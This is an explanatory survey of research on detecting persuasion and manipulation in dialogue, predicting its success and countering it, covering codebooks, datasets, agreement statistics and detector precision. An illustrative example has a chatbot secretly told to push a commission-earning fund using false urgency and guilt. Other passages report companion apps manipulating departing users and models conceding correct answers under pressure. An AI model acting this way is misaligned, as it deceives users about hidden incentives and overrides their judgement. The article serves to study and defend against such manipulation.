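# Detecting persuasion in dialogue, predicting its success, and countering it

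## The three tasks and the terms they share

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication. The persuader attempts this change, and the target is the person or AI model they try to influence. Researchers in computational linguistics, human-computer interaction and AI safety have built systems for three tasks: detecting persuasion in a text or conversation, predicting whether it will work, and countering it, which means protecting the target from unjustified influence. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which can be the persuader, the target or the system that monitors the conversation.

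### An investment conversation

A man with £5,000 in a savings account asks a chatbot, "Should I start investing?" The company that runs the chatbot earns commission on a high-risk fund and has instructed it to steer customers to that fund without mentioning the commission. The chatbot first replies, reasonably, that inflation is reducing the value of his savings and that shares have usually earned more than cash over long periods. The man says he is afraid of losing the money. The chatbot answers, "Most people your age have already started. The Summit Fund closes to new investors on Friday, and you don't want to be the one explaining to your family why you waited." He asks how much he would need to put in.

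The conversation is invented, but its opening question and hidden commercial aim come from an experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 1,035 people sought everyday advice from an AI assistant, and each rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to it. For the investing question, the statement was "Investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial". If the man rates it 40 beforehand and 58 afterwards, his belief shift, the later rating minus the earlier one, is +18.

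A detector reads the messages and labels them. For the reply about Friday, it might output "manipulative" and list the tactics, or kinds of appeal, that the message uses: social proof (other people have done it), scarcity and guilt. For the reply about inflation, it might output "evidence" or nothing at all. Whether these labels are correct doesn't depend on how the man responded.

A success predictor estimates how much the conversation will change his rating, without having to identify any tactics. Given the transcript, the statement and his initial rating of 40, it might output 52, a predicted shift of +12, which is six points too low.

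A defender acts on the man's behalf. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) built one as a chat interface that names the tactic in a message, highlights the wording and discloses the hidden incentive. Here it would tell him about the commission and mark the Friday deadline as pressure. If the man had sent an AI agent to shop for him, the agent would be the target and might have to defend itself, and the output would be a decision to buy or decline. In either case, a good defender does not dispute the point about inflation, because it is a real reason to think about investing.

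### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and deception

Writers disagree about how much the word "persuasion" covers. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) reserves it for offering reasons that the other person can evaluate. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any influence on beliefs or actions that the target can, at least in theory, resist. The wider definition suits detection better, because a detector has to pick up appeals to guilt and scarcity as well as arguments. A persuasion attempt, then, is a message meant to change what someone believes or does, whether or not it works.

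El-Sayed and colleagues' umbrella term covers both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which gets round a person's reasoning, for example by hiding an aim or exploiting a weakness. Their own definition of manipulation, written for the output of AI systems, has three conditions. The output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It must do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to degrade the person's decision-making or their control over it. They also draw on the bioethics literature to distinguish influence that bypasses reason by working outside awareness from influence that counters reason by stirring up an emotion that conflicts with the person's own judgement. The line about the man's family would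 counter his reasoning, since he is aware of the guilt he feels.

In this scheme, deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. The reply is deceptive if the Summit Fund is not closing on Friday. Even if the deadline is real, the message can be manipulative, because the deadline may rush the man into buying before he has resolved his doubts. Coercion, by contrast, restricts a person's options until only one makes sense, as a bank would do if it froze the man's savings until he bought the fund.

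Real conversations mix these forms. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. The investment conversation also mixes forms, so a single label for all of it would lose information.

The same paper distinguishes two kinds of harm that influence can do. Process harm occurs when an influence bypasses or subverts someone's reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm occurs when the person ends up worse off. Either can occur without the other. Someone may be rationally persuaded by sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. This is outcome harm without process harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes the reverse case, in which a woman who has decided to leave an abusive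 partner is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. She is better off, but many people would still prefer that the friend had found another way. Similarly, if the Summit Fund doubled in value, the man would profit, but the chatbot would still have pushed him past his own judgement.

The distinction between process harm and outcome harm matters for both regulation and evaluation. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which is largely a test of outcomes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) as a proxy for process harm, and efficacy (how much people's beliefs and behaviour change) as a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is a loose proxy, because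 a changed belief need not be a harmful one.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

On one influential view, the chatbot's conduct is manipulative because the man does not know about the commission. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They argue that people who know about an influence can weigh it along with everything else, so the decision remains their own.

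The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the requirement in *(Online) Manipulation*. In one of his counterexamples, borrowed from Anne Barnhill, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her over a weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. The guilt trip can be obvious to her and still make her cancel. In another, an expert in online marketing starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them but still begins to doubt her plans.

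Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator is usually trying to guilt or tempt the target covertly and failing to hide it. That may be true of some guilt trips. It is harder to believe of the teenager in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who nags for a new phone, since the teenager never hides the aim.

Klenk also has an argument that does not rest on intuitions about examples. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, the salesman has manipulated the buyer only if the buyer fails to see through him, so whether the same words counted as manipulation would depend on how alert the buyer was. Klenk thinks it should depend on what the persuader does. On his account, a persuader manipulates when he chooses a means of influence without regard to whether it reveals to the target any reasons for doing what the persuader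 wants. Klenk first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he switched to "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested laziness, while many manipulators scheme carefully.

Philosophers have not agreed on how to define manipulation, and some doubt that any single definition will fit both trickery and open pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's "full awareness or understanding" and notes that researchers disagree about how to identify it. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour by language models over several turns of conversation, defines manipulation as covert. The choice of definition affects the data, because an annotator who applied *CogManip*'s strictly could leave out the father's guilt trip, which Klenk would count. Klenk's point about the car salesman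 seems more useful for detection, because a detector has the persuader's words but usually no evidence of what the target noticed. Defining manipulation as getting round a person's reasoning includes the open cases and treats concealment as one common method.

### What counts as the right answer

Each task needs a source of truth, something to check the system's output against. These differ more than the inputs do.

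| Task | Input | Output | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A message or conversation | A label, such as "manipulative" or the name of a tactic | Human labels |
| Prediction | The conversation, the target's earlier belief, sometimes a profile of the target | An expected change in belief or behaviour | A measured change |
| Countering | A persuasion attempt and whatever bears on its merits | An action, such as a warning, a refusal or a change of answer | A judgement about which changes are justified |

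Iyer and Sycara (2019), in *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text*, divide successful persuasion into an attempt by the persuader and its uptake by the other party, and limit detection to the attempt. They took 1,000 arguments from Reddit debates, US Supreme Court hearings and political speeches, and had two crowd workers assign each one to one of 14 tactics or mark it as no argument. The workers agreed about 65% of the time, and the researchers resolved the conflicts by hand. A detector that learns from such labels is therefore learning how readers judge a text.

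In the prediction task, the correct answer is the rating given by the person being persuaded. Shen and colleagues gave language models the conversation, the belief statement and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. In some runs they also included demographic details and personality scores. Participants gave their final ratings right after the conversation, so a model tested on those ratings is predicting an immediate change, which may not last.

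Evaluating how well a model counters persuasion requires knowing which answer is correct, and neither labels nor ratings provide that. *Correction or Manipulation* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses questions with known answers. It sorts them by whether a model answers correctly, then has a simulated user push for a different answer, with the same kinds of pressure in both groups. A concession, meaning that the model adopts the user's answer, is a mistake if the model was right and an improvement if it was wrong. A model that never conceded would keep all its correct answers, but users could never correct its wrong ones. Training can produce something close to this. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to resist became much worse at accepting right answers.

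Most advice can't be checked against a known correct answer. Whether the man should have moved from 40 to 58 depends on what moved him. Perhaps the argument about inflation moved him 6 points and the Friday deadline 12, but nobody can observe that split, and he may not know it himself. For political questions, *DeliberationBench* (Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a substitute for the correct answer. It compares a language model's effect on people's views with the effect of deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue at length before giving an opinion, on the same questions. This standard relies on the assumption that people in such polls change their minds mainly for reasons they endorse, and the paper presents it as a starting point.

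### The basic measures

Precision is the share of flagged messages that annotators labeled manipulative, and recall is the share of messages labeled manipulative that the detector flags. Suppose annotators labeled 16 of 100 messages manipulative, and a detector flags 10 messages, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 8/10, or 0.80, and its recall is 8/16, or 0.50.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.62 here. It stays low if either one is low. A detector that flagged all 100 messages would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.16 and an F1 of 0.28.

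Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two people each mark 20 of the same 100 messages as manipulative. They agree on 10 manipulative messages and 70 harmless ones, so they agree 80% of the time. If each had marked 20 messages at random, they would be expected to agree on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The 65% that Iyer and Sycara report is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. If their workers had used all 15 options equally often, chance agreement would be about 7% and kappa about 0.63. If a few tactics took most of the labels, chance agreement would be higher and kappa lower.

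Correlation describes how closely a success predictor's estimates rise and fall with the measured changes. The usual measure, Pearson's r, runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Spearman's ρ uses the same scale but compares rank order. Neither shows whether the estimates are the right size. If three people shift by 0, 10 and 20 points and a predictor outputs 20, 30 and 40, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every estimate is 20 points too high. Shen and colleagues therefore also report the average size of the error and whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.

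## Detecting persuasive messages in conversation

Researchers usually start building a detector by choosing what unit of text to label and writing a codebook that defines the labels. People then label the text using the codebook, and the researchers measure how well they agree. Finally, the researchers train a classifier on the labeled text and test it on conversations it has not seen. The early choices constrain the later ones because a classifier can at best reproduce the labels it learns from.

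### The unit and the codebook

Annotators can label each sentence, each turn (everything one speaker says before the other replies) or the whole conversation. In the investment conversation, the chatbot's turn about the Summit Fund combines social proof, scarcity and guilt, so an annotator labelling turns must give it several labels or pick one. An annotator labelling sentences can mark "Most people your age have already started" as social proof and label the deadline separately. A single label for the whole conversation may be enough for an audit, but it can't help the man while he is still deciding.

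Codebooks also differ in how finely they divide tactics. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) sorts them into appeals to logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility. It treats these three appeals, which come from Aristotle, as a minimal set into which every other strategy fits. Its classifiers are probes, simple models that read a language model's internal activations. Other codebooks have 10 or 25 categories. A shorter list gives the classifier more examples of each label. However, a three-way scheme would probably put the Friday deadline and the remark about the man's family together under emotion, and a defender would want to answer them differently because the deadline is a factual claim that someone can check.

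### Hostage negotiations

One of the first sets of conversations labelled for persuasion came from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. In *Persuasion detection in conversation*, Gilbert (2010) used 37 transcripts of hostage negotiations. Young, Martell and colleagues (2011) explain in *A microtext corpus for persuasion detection in dialog* that negotiations were chosen because Twitter, text messages and chat rooms contained few direct attempts to persuade. Even in the negotiations, fewer than 12% of the 18,847 utterances were persuasive, and the share in a single transcript ranged from about 5% to 20%.

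The codebook drew on the six principles of persuasion in the psychologist Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*. People tend to return favours (reciprocity), stick to what they have already said or done (commitment and consistency), follow what others do (social proof), agree with people they like (liking), defer to experts and officials (authority) and want what is running out (scarcity). Gilbert added a category called "reason" in the first round of labelling. Three annotators treated each turn as one utterance and, when a turn contained several kinds of persuasion, ranked them by importance.

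The annotators did not agree very well at first, with Cohen's kappa averaging about 0.41 on transcripts of more than 200 utterances. They found "reason" hard to apply and were inconsistent about the hostage takers, who were also trying to persuade the police. Gilbert's team dropped "reason", added "other" for persuasive utterances that Cialdini's principles did not cover, and improved the definitions and examples. Average kappa rose to 0.78. The annotators then settled their remaining disagreements to produce the final corpus. It has nine labels because the team split commitment from consistency and added "other" and "not persuasive".

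When most utterances get the same label, kappa can be low even if annotators usually agree. For example, if two annotators each labeled 12% of utterances persuasive and the rest not persuasive, a kappa of 0.41 would mean they agreed on about 88% of utterances, and a kappa of 0.78 would mean about 95%.

The improvement probably came partly from better definitions and partly from removing the hardest category. As a result, the final codebook has no category for giving someone a reason, which is the most ordinary way to persuade them. An argument would presumably fall under "other", along with every other tactic that Cialdini left out. A classifier trained on these labels therefore can't learn to distinguish the chatbot's point about inflation from a kind of pressure that the codebook doesn't list.

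### The first classifiers

Young and colleagues extracted single words and pairs of nearby words from the transcripts to use as classifier features. One version of the pairs ignored the distance between the words, so "put the gun down" and "put your own gun down" both produced the pair "put … down". Another version recorded the distance, so "put … down" counted as a different feature in each phrase.

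They trained three standard classifiers on these features. Naive Bayes estimates how much more often each feature occurs in persuasive utterances than in others, and combines the estimates as if the features were independent. Maximum entropy, also known as logistic regression, fits the weights of all the features jointly, so two features that always appear together are not counted twice. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the two groups of utterances by the widest margin.

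Ortiz (2010), in *Machine learning techniques for persuasion detection in conversation*, reports that all three techniques consistently beat the baseline F1 score, "but not at a level that would be useful for real world applications". The techniques were meant to alert intelligence analysts to an enemy's attempts at persuasion.

One reason for the weak results may be that some of the most predictive features were specific to the situations in the corpus. Features that predicted persuasion included "that gun", "your safety", "your family" and "I guarantee", while "hello", "hang up" and "um hum" predicted its absence. "I guarantee" might signal persuasion in many settings, but "that gun" does so only where somebody is holding one, so a detector that relied on it would be useless on a conversation about investment funds. Ortiz found a similar problem within the corpus, where the transcripts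 from the 1993 siege of the Branch Davidians, a religious group in Waco, Texas, differed significantly from those of the other negotiations.

### The donation dialogues

Most later work on dialogue used a much friendlier corpus, from *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019). The researchers paired up workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned one to persuade the other, the target, to give part of their earnings from the task to the charity Save the Children. Persuaders received tips on strategies with example sentences, but targets knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Each person had to complete at least ten turns, and afterwards both privately entered how much they would give. The researchers collected 1,017 dialogues and labelled 300 of them.

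Half the turns contained more than two sentences with different meanings, so the researchers labelled sentences rather than turns. Seven of the ten strategies are appeals:

- logical appeal, emotion appeal and credibility appeal
- foot-in-the-door, which starts with a small request
- self-modelling, in which persuaders say that they will donate themselves
- personal story
- donation information, such as how the payment works

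The other three are questions, one each about the charity, the target's views and the target's experience. Everything else a persuader writes, such as a greeting, counts as "non-strategy". The targets' sentences have a separate set of labels, some of which record resistance to the request.

Four research assistants developed the scheme on ten conversations and then practised on five more, where they reached a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70 in every category. (Alpha measures agreement, like kappa, but works with more than two labellers.) Each then coded conversations separately. The agreement is decent but rests on very little text. Personal stories occur 91 times in 300 dialogues, so five conversations would contain one or two, and agreement on so few is weak evidence that people can recognise the category reliably.

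Of the 4,313 persuader sentences in the labelled dialogues, 2,576 (60%) contain a persuasion strategy. That is about five times the rate in the hostage negotiations. The higher rate is unsurprising because the researchers assigned one party to persuade and counted only that party's sentences.

Wang and colleagues trained a neural network that combined the words of the sentence with the target's previous message, the turn's position in the conversation, a sentiment score and spelling features. It labelled 74.8% of sentences correctly. Always answering "non-strategy" would have been right for 1,737 of the 4,313 sentences, or 40%. The paper instead reports a "majority vote" baseline of 18.1%, which matches the share of credibility appeals, the most common strategy. The network did far better than either baseline, but its advantage is smaller than the published comparison implies.

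The network's macro F1 was lower, at 59.6%. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so the 91 personal stories count as much as the 1,737 non-strategy sentences. The network often labeled personal stories as emotion appeals. It also confused foot-in-the-door with logical appeal, as it might in the sentence "Even five cents can help save children's life", which asks for little and gives a reason. The researchers gave each sentence only its most salient label, so in cases like this the classifier may be marked wrong for a label that a reasonable reader would accept.

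### Does the rest of the conversation help?

Some sentences can be recognized as persuasion only from the sentence before them. In one dialogue the target asks, "Do you donate to this charity?" and the persuader answers, "I do." The correct label is self-modelling, but it can't be identified from those two words alone. Similarly, "They work in many countries across the world" reads like plain information unless the reader knows that a doubtful target has just asked about the charity.

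A system can use this information by treating detection as sequence labelling, which means that it labels all the utterances of a conversation together. Chen, Ghosal and colleagues (2020), in *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding*, tried this on the donation dialogues with a conditional random field, a model that scores a whole sequence of labels at once:

P(Y | C) = (1/Z) × ∏ⱼ φ₁(yⱼ₋₁, yⱼ) × φ₂(yⱼ, cⱼ)

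Here cⱼ is a numerical representation of utterance j and yⱼ is its label. The term φ₂ measures how well the label fits the utterance, and φ₁, which an ordinary classifier lacks, measures how plausible the label is after the previous one. Z scales the results so that the probabilities of all possible label sequences add up to 1.

Suppose that for "They work in many countries", φ₂ is 3 for "non-strategy" and 2 for "credibility appeal". An ordinary classifier picks "non-strategy". But if the target's previous sentence was a question about the organisation, φ₁ might be 1 for "non-strategy" and 4 for "credibility appeal". The products are 3 and 8, so the label changes. (These numbers are invented, and a real system compares whole sequences, so later utterances also affect the choice.)

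This made almost no difference, even though questions about the organisation often precede credibility appeals in the data. The models in the table all start from RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, and the scores are macro F1 in per cent.

| What the model uses | Persuader's labels | Target's labels |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 63.3 | 50.5 |
| The sentence and earlier conversation | 64.1 | 51.9 |
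| The whole conversation and each speaker's own history | 65.5 | 52.5 |
| The same, plus neighbouring labels | 65.3 | 52.3 |
| The same, plus neighbouring labels, with Transformers | 65.2 | 51.6 |

The middle three rows use LSTMs, networks that read a sequence in order and keep a memory of what came before. Context raises the score by about a point, and tracking each speaker separately raises it a little more, but adding the neighbouring labels lowers it by a fraction of a point. The Transformers in the last row, which use the architecture behind today's large language models, did no better than the older networks. Adding the neighbouring labels raised their score on the persuader's side by 0.6 points, but from a lower starting score.

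Chen and colleagues published these as negative results and offered an explanation for each. Persuasion follows no strict order. Apart from a few common pairs, such as one credibility appeal after another, most label sequences in the data are rare, so φ₁ has little regularity to capture. The researchers trained the Transformer layers from scratch on a few hundred dialogues, which was probably too little data for them to learn how the order of utterances matters. This second result is not evidence against large language models, which have already learned about order from vast amounts of text during pretraining.

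A comparison across tasks supports the first explanation. In *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding*, Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2020) tested the same kinds of model on several labelling tasks, with and without the surrounding conversation. They measured weighted F1, in which common labels count for more. Context raised the score from 85.7 to 95.5 for recognising what a customer wanted from a booking service, and from 54.1 to 62.7 for recognising emotions in acted conversations. For persuaders' strategies, the score slipped from 72.0 to 71.9 with context, although a model that also kept track of each speaker reached 72.9. Customers tend to pursue the same request until it is met, and angry speakers tend to stay angry for a while, so the previous label is a good guess at the next. It is a less reliable guess for persuaders because they switch tactics more often.

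So context matters a lot for a sentence like "I do", but the strategy of most sentences in this corpus is clear without it. Sometimes the relevant context is far back, which the average doesn't show. Chen and colleagues found that their models did badly when a target refused early on and agreed much later. A live detector can't read later messages, but they don't seem to help. A network that read only the earlier messages scored 64.1 on the persuader's labels, and one that also read the later messages scored 64.0.

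### How scores vary by technique and language

A larger body of research looks for persuasion techniques in news articles and social media posts. Annotators usually mark passages in texts written for many readers, with no particular target who replies. This research is therefore a poor guide to turn-taking, but it has produced more detailed codebooks and covers more languages.

Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, labelled 222 documents with 25 techniques. The Bulgarian and Polish texts are parliamentary debates, and the Russian ones are posts from the messaging platform Telegram. Two native speakers annotated each document and a third person checked the result. Roughly half of all sentences contained at least one technique. The researchers then trained a separate model for each language to find the techniques in single sentences.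 Its F1 scores ranged from 0 to 0.68:

| Technique | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Casting doubt | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Loaded language | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Appeal to values | 0 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Appeal to authority | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| False equivalence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 25 (macro F1) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Much of this variation reflects how many training examples each model had. The Polish model had 176 training sentences with appeals to values, while the Bulgarian model had 41. The Russian training set was about a third the size of the others and came from a different kind of text, so its low scores are not evidence that persuasion is harder to detect in Russian. Some of the zeros are also unreliable because they are based on few test examples. The Bulgarian test set contained only six appeals to authority, so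 detecting two of them would have raised the model's score well above zero.

Scarcity of data is only part of the explanation, because the annotators also struggled with whataboutism, straw men, red herrings and false equivalence. To recognise a straw man, a reader has to remember what the opponent said, perhaps several speeches ago, and notice that the new version slightly distorts it. A model given one sentence at a time can do this only by luck. The surrounding text should therefore matter much more here than in the donation dialogues, where the ten strategies are mostly recognisable from their wording.

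Piskorski and colleagues also asked five large language models to sort sentences into six broad groups of techniques, without giving them any examples. Their micro F1 scores, calculated from all the decisions pooled together, ranged from 0.25 to 0.40. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better. The scores do show that a general-purpose model of that generation couldn't replace a trained detector just by being given the category names.

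### From a test score to a live alarm

None of these scores measures how often a detector's flags would be wrong in use, because that depends on how common persuasion is. Suppose 12% of 1,000 conversational turns are persuasive, roughly the rate in the hostage negotiations. That makes 120 persuasive turns and 880 others. A detector with a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 would catch 84 of the 120 and wrongly flag 88 of the 880, so 51% of its 172 flags would be wrong.

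The general formula is

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

where the base rate is the share of turns that really are persuasive. The same detector looks excellent or nearly useless depending on where it runs:

| Base rate | Correct flags per 1,000 turns | False flags per 1,000 turns | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, as for persuaders in the donation dialogues | 420 | 40 | 0.91 |
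| 12%, as in the hostage negotiations | 84 | 88 | 0.49 |
| 2%, as might hold in everyday chat | 14 | 98 | 0.13 |

This is a reason to distrust results from a corpus in which one party is instructed to persuade. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because when 12% of turns are persuasive, the detector labels 87.6% of turns correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would label 88% correctly.

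Whether a precision of 0.49 is good enough depends on who receives the flags. An analyst who reads transcripts afterwards could read 172 turns instead of 1,000 and still find 84 of the 120 attempts. Someone using the detector during a conversation would get so many false alarms that most people would switch it off. If the detector's errors are independent, a 20-turn conversation with no persuasion in it has an 88% chance of setting off at least one.

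If the designer made the alarm wait for five flags, it would go off in only about 4% of those harmless conversations. But a persuader who made two persuasive moves in 20 turns would set it off only about one time in six, and by the fifth flag the target may already have agreed. The alternative is to lower the false-positive rate. For nine in ten flags to be correct at a base rate of 12%, with recall still at 0.70, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1% of ordinary turns. Requiring stronger evidence for each flag would reduce false positives, but it would normally reduce recall too.

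Even the 84 correct flags don't distinguish harmful persuasion from helpful persuasion. They would include a police negotiator's message telling a frightened man that his family wants him to come out safely, and interrupting that conversation with a warning could do harm.

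## Telling manipulation from ordinary persuasion

The wording of a message often shows that it appeals to scarcity, but rarely shows whether the appeal is manipulative. The line about the Summit Fund closing on Friday could be useful information, a lie or a way to rush the man into buying. To tell these cases apart, a detector needs information about the speaker's aim, the facts and the relationship between the two parties, which may all be missing from the transcript.

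### The same reply with a different label

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), which studies AI assistants that target a vulnerability the user has disclosed, tests how much the listener's circumstances matter. The researchers took replies that pushed the user towards something and paired each with a second version of the user's message that differed only in the sentence containing the disclosure. Two judges then labelled the new pairs. Of the 4,810 pairs in the resulting data, 4,226 contain a reply whose label changed with the message.

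The researchers trained a small language model on these pairs and measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen manipulative example above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The model reached 50.9% when it read only the reply, 58.6% when it read only the user's message and 95.6% when it read both. The design nearly guaranteed the low reply-only score, because most replies appear in the data under both labels. The score for reading both is more informative, because it shows that a small model can learn which combinations of message and reply are manipulative. The pairs are rather artificial, though. The judges found only 40% of the original pairs and 14% of the altered ones natural.

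A speaker's aim is harder to supply than a missing sentence, so one solution is to label something that readers can see. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) generated 630 chatbot conversations to study whether a detector can separate product recommendations that the user requested from unsolicited ones. The man with £5,000 asked whether to invest without asking for a fund, so such a detector could flag the Summit Fund recommendation without knowing about the commission. It would miss a biased answer to a customer who asked which fund to buy.

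A narrow question also makes it easier for raters to agree. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) looked only at how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. Two raters checked the replies for six tactics, such as suggesting that the user is leaving too soon, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was at least 0.91 for every app. No dataset that covers manipulation in general has agreement close to that. Across five apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, while a sixth app, Flourish, produced none.

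### Where the labelled conversations come from

Five datasets support most of the work on general detectors. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses film scripts. Three students read each of 4,000 dialogues between two characters and decided whether it contained manipulation. If so, they could also tag up to three of 11 techniques, such as evasion or playing the victim, and up to two of five vulnerabilities in the target, such as naivety. Film characters tend to be more openly cruel than real people, so a detector trained on them may learn to detect hostility instead of manipulation. The researchers noticed that even without such training, ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to label a dialogue manipulative because it contained profanity.

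*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) introduced MultiManip, a dataset of dialogues from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, including conversations among several people. All the contestants know they are competing for a prize, so a detector trained on their talk might treat ordinary alliance-building as manipulation. However, with 220 dialogues, the dataset is more useful for testing than for training.

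Courtrooms pose a related problem, because influencing the judge or jury is part of a lawyer's job. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) introduces LegalCon, a dataset of 1,063 courtroom conversations, many of them about 1,000 words long, with labels for the main manipulator and the techniques used. The dataset mixes US Supreme Court arguments with staged television programmes such as *The People's Court*. If most of the manipulation is in the television disputes, a detector could score well by telling the two sources apart without learning to detect manipulation.

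ReaMent is the closest of the five to everyday speech. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, took its 5,000 dialogues from automatic transcripts of web videos. The dialogues include hesitations and interruptions, but they average only 80 words and don't capture tone of voice. Although the dialogues come from web videos, ReaMent is not fully independent of MentalManip. The researchers used MentalManip's list of key phrases to find some of the candidate dialogues, and they accepted only annotators who matched MentalManip's labels on at least 85 of 100 test dialogues.

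For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had language models write both sides of 553 conversations between a chatbot and a user. The chatbot had instructions to be helpful, to be persuasive, or to push the user towards a particular option with one of seven tactics from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on manipulation. These conversations resemble the investment example most closely. But because a model also wrote the user's lines, the pressure may be more obvious, and the user more compliant, than in real conversations.

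| Dataset | Source | Conversations | Share labelled manipulative | Agreement on whether a conversation is manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | Films | 4,000 | 70% | 0.60 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| MultiManip | Reality television | 220 | About 50% | 0.43 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| LegalCon | Courts and television court shows | 1,063 | 62% | 0.68 (Cohen's kappa, 100 dialogues) |
| ReaMent | Web videos | 5,000 | 68% | 0.52 (Fleiss' kappa) |
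| ChatbotManip | Generated chatbot conversations | 553 | Roughly 70% | 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha, 100 conversations) |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers. The share for ChatbotManip is an estimate from the rates for each kind of instruction.

Annotators agree much less about which tactic a speaker used. In LegalCon, agreement drops from 0.68 to 0.41 when they have to identify the tactic. In ChatbotManip, it drops from 0.61 to 0.23 for guilt-tripping and 0.17 for negging (making people feel bad about themselves so that they comply). A detector trained to name the tactic therefore learns from labels that other annotators might not reproduce.

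The high shares of manipulation in the datasets result from how the researchers built them. Manipulation is rare in ordinary talk, so most of the teams first searched for suspicious conversations. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 over the film corpus, checked 1,378 dialogues that it had flagged, and judged only 464 manipulative.

A detector that always answers "manipulative" would score fairly well. On the MentalManip dialogues where all three annotators agreed, it would be right 69% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4 Turbo when asked without examples. These scores are also a poor guide to precision in everyday use. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues (35%) and caught 68% of the manipulative ones in the test set. If 2% of conversations were manipulative and these rates held, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

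### Asking what each speaker wants

People often judge a conversation by working out what each speaker is after. *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (Ma, Na and colleagues, 2024) prompts GPT-4 to do the same. The model reads the whole dialogue and summarises each speaker's intent separately. It then receives the dialogue with both summaries and decides whether there is manipulation.

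The test used about 875 MentalManip dialogues, roughly 605 of them manipulative. It compared this method with a plain question, a prompt with three labelled examples, and chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step. The top row of the table is calculated from the reported figures.

| Method | Manipulative dialogues missed | Harmless dialogues flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
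| Always answer "manipulative" | 0 | About 270 | 0.69 |
| Plain question | 187 | 96 | 0.677 |
| Three examples | 180 | 94 | 0.687 |
| Chain of thought | 159 | 101 | 0.703 |
| Intent summaries | 130 | 110 | 0.726 |

Intent summaries gave the best result, with 57 fewer misses and 14 more false alarms than the plain question. But the method beats always giving the same answer by less than four percentage points, and it still flags about 40% of the harmless dialogues.

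The researchers also checked the summaries of 50 manipulative dialogues and found that they identified the right manipulator 82% of the time. Two people doing the same task agreed on 74% of the dialogues before discussing their disagreements. Because the check used only manipulative dialogues, it doesn't measure how often the model invents a bad motive for an innocent speaker. That error matters more in practice, because most speakers are innocent. A summary also can't contain an aim that leaves no trace in the conversation, such as the chatbot's commission.

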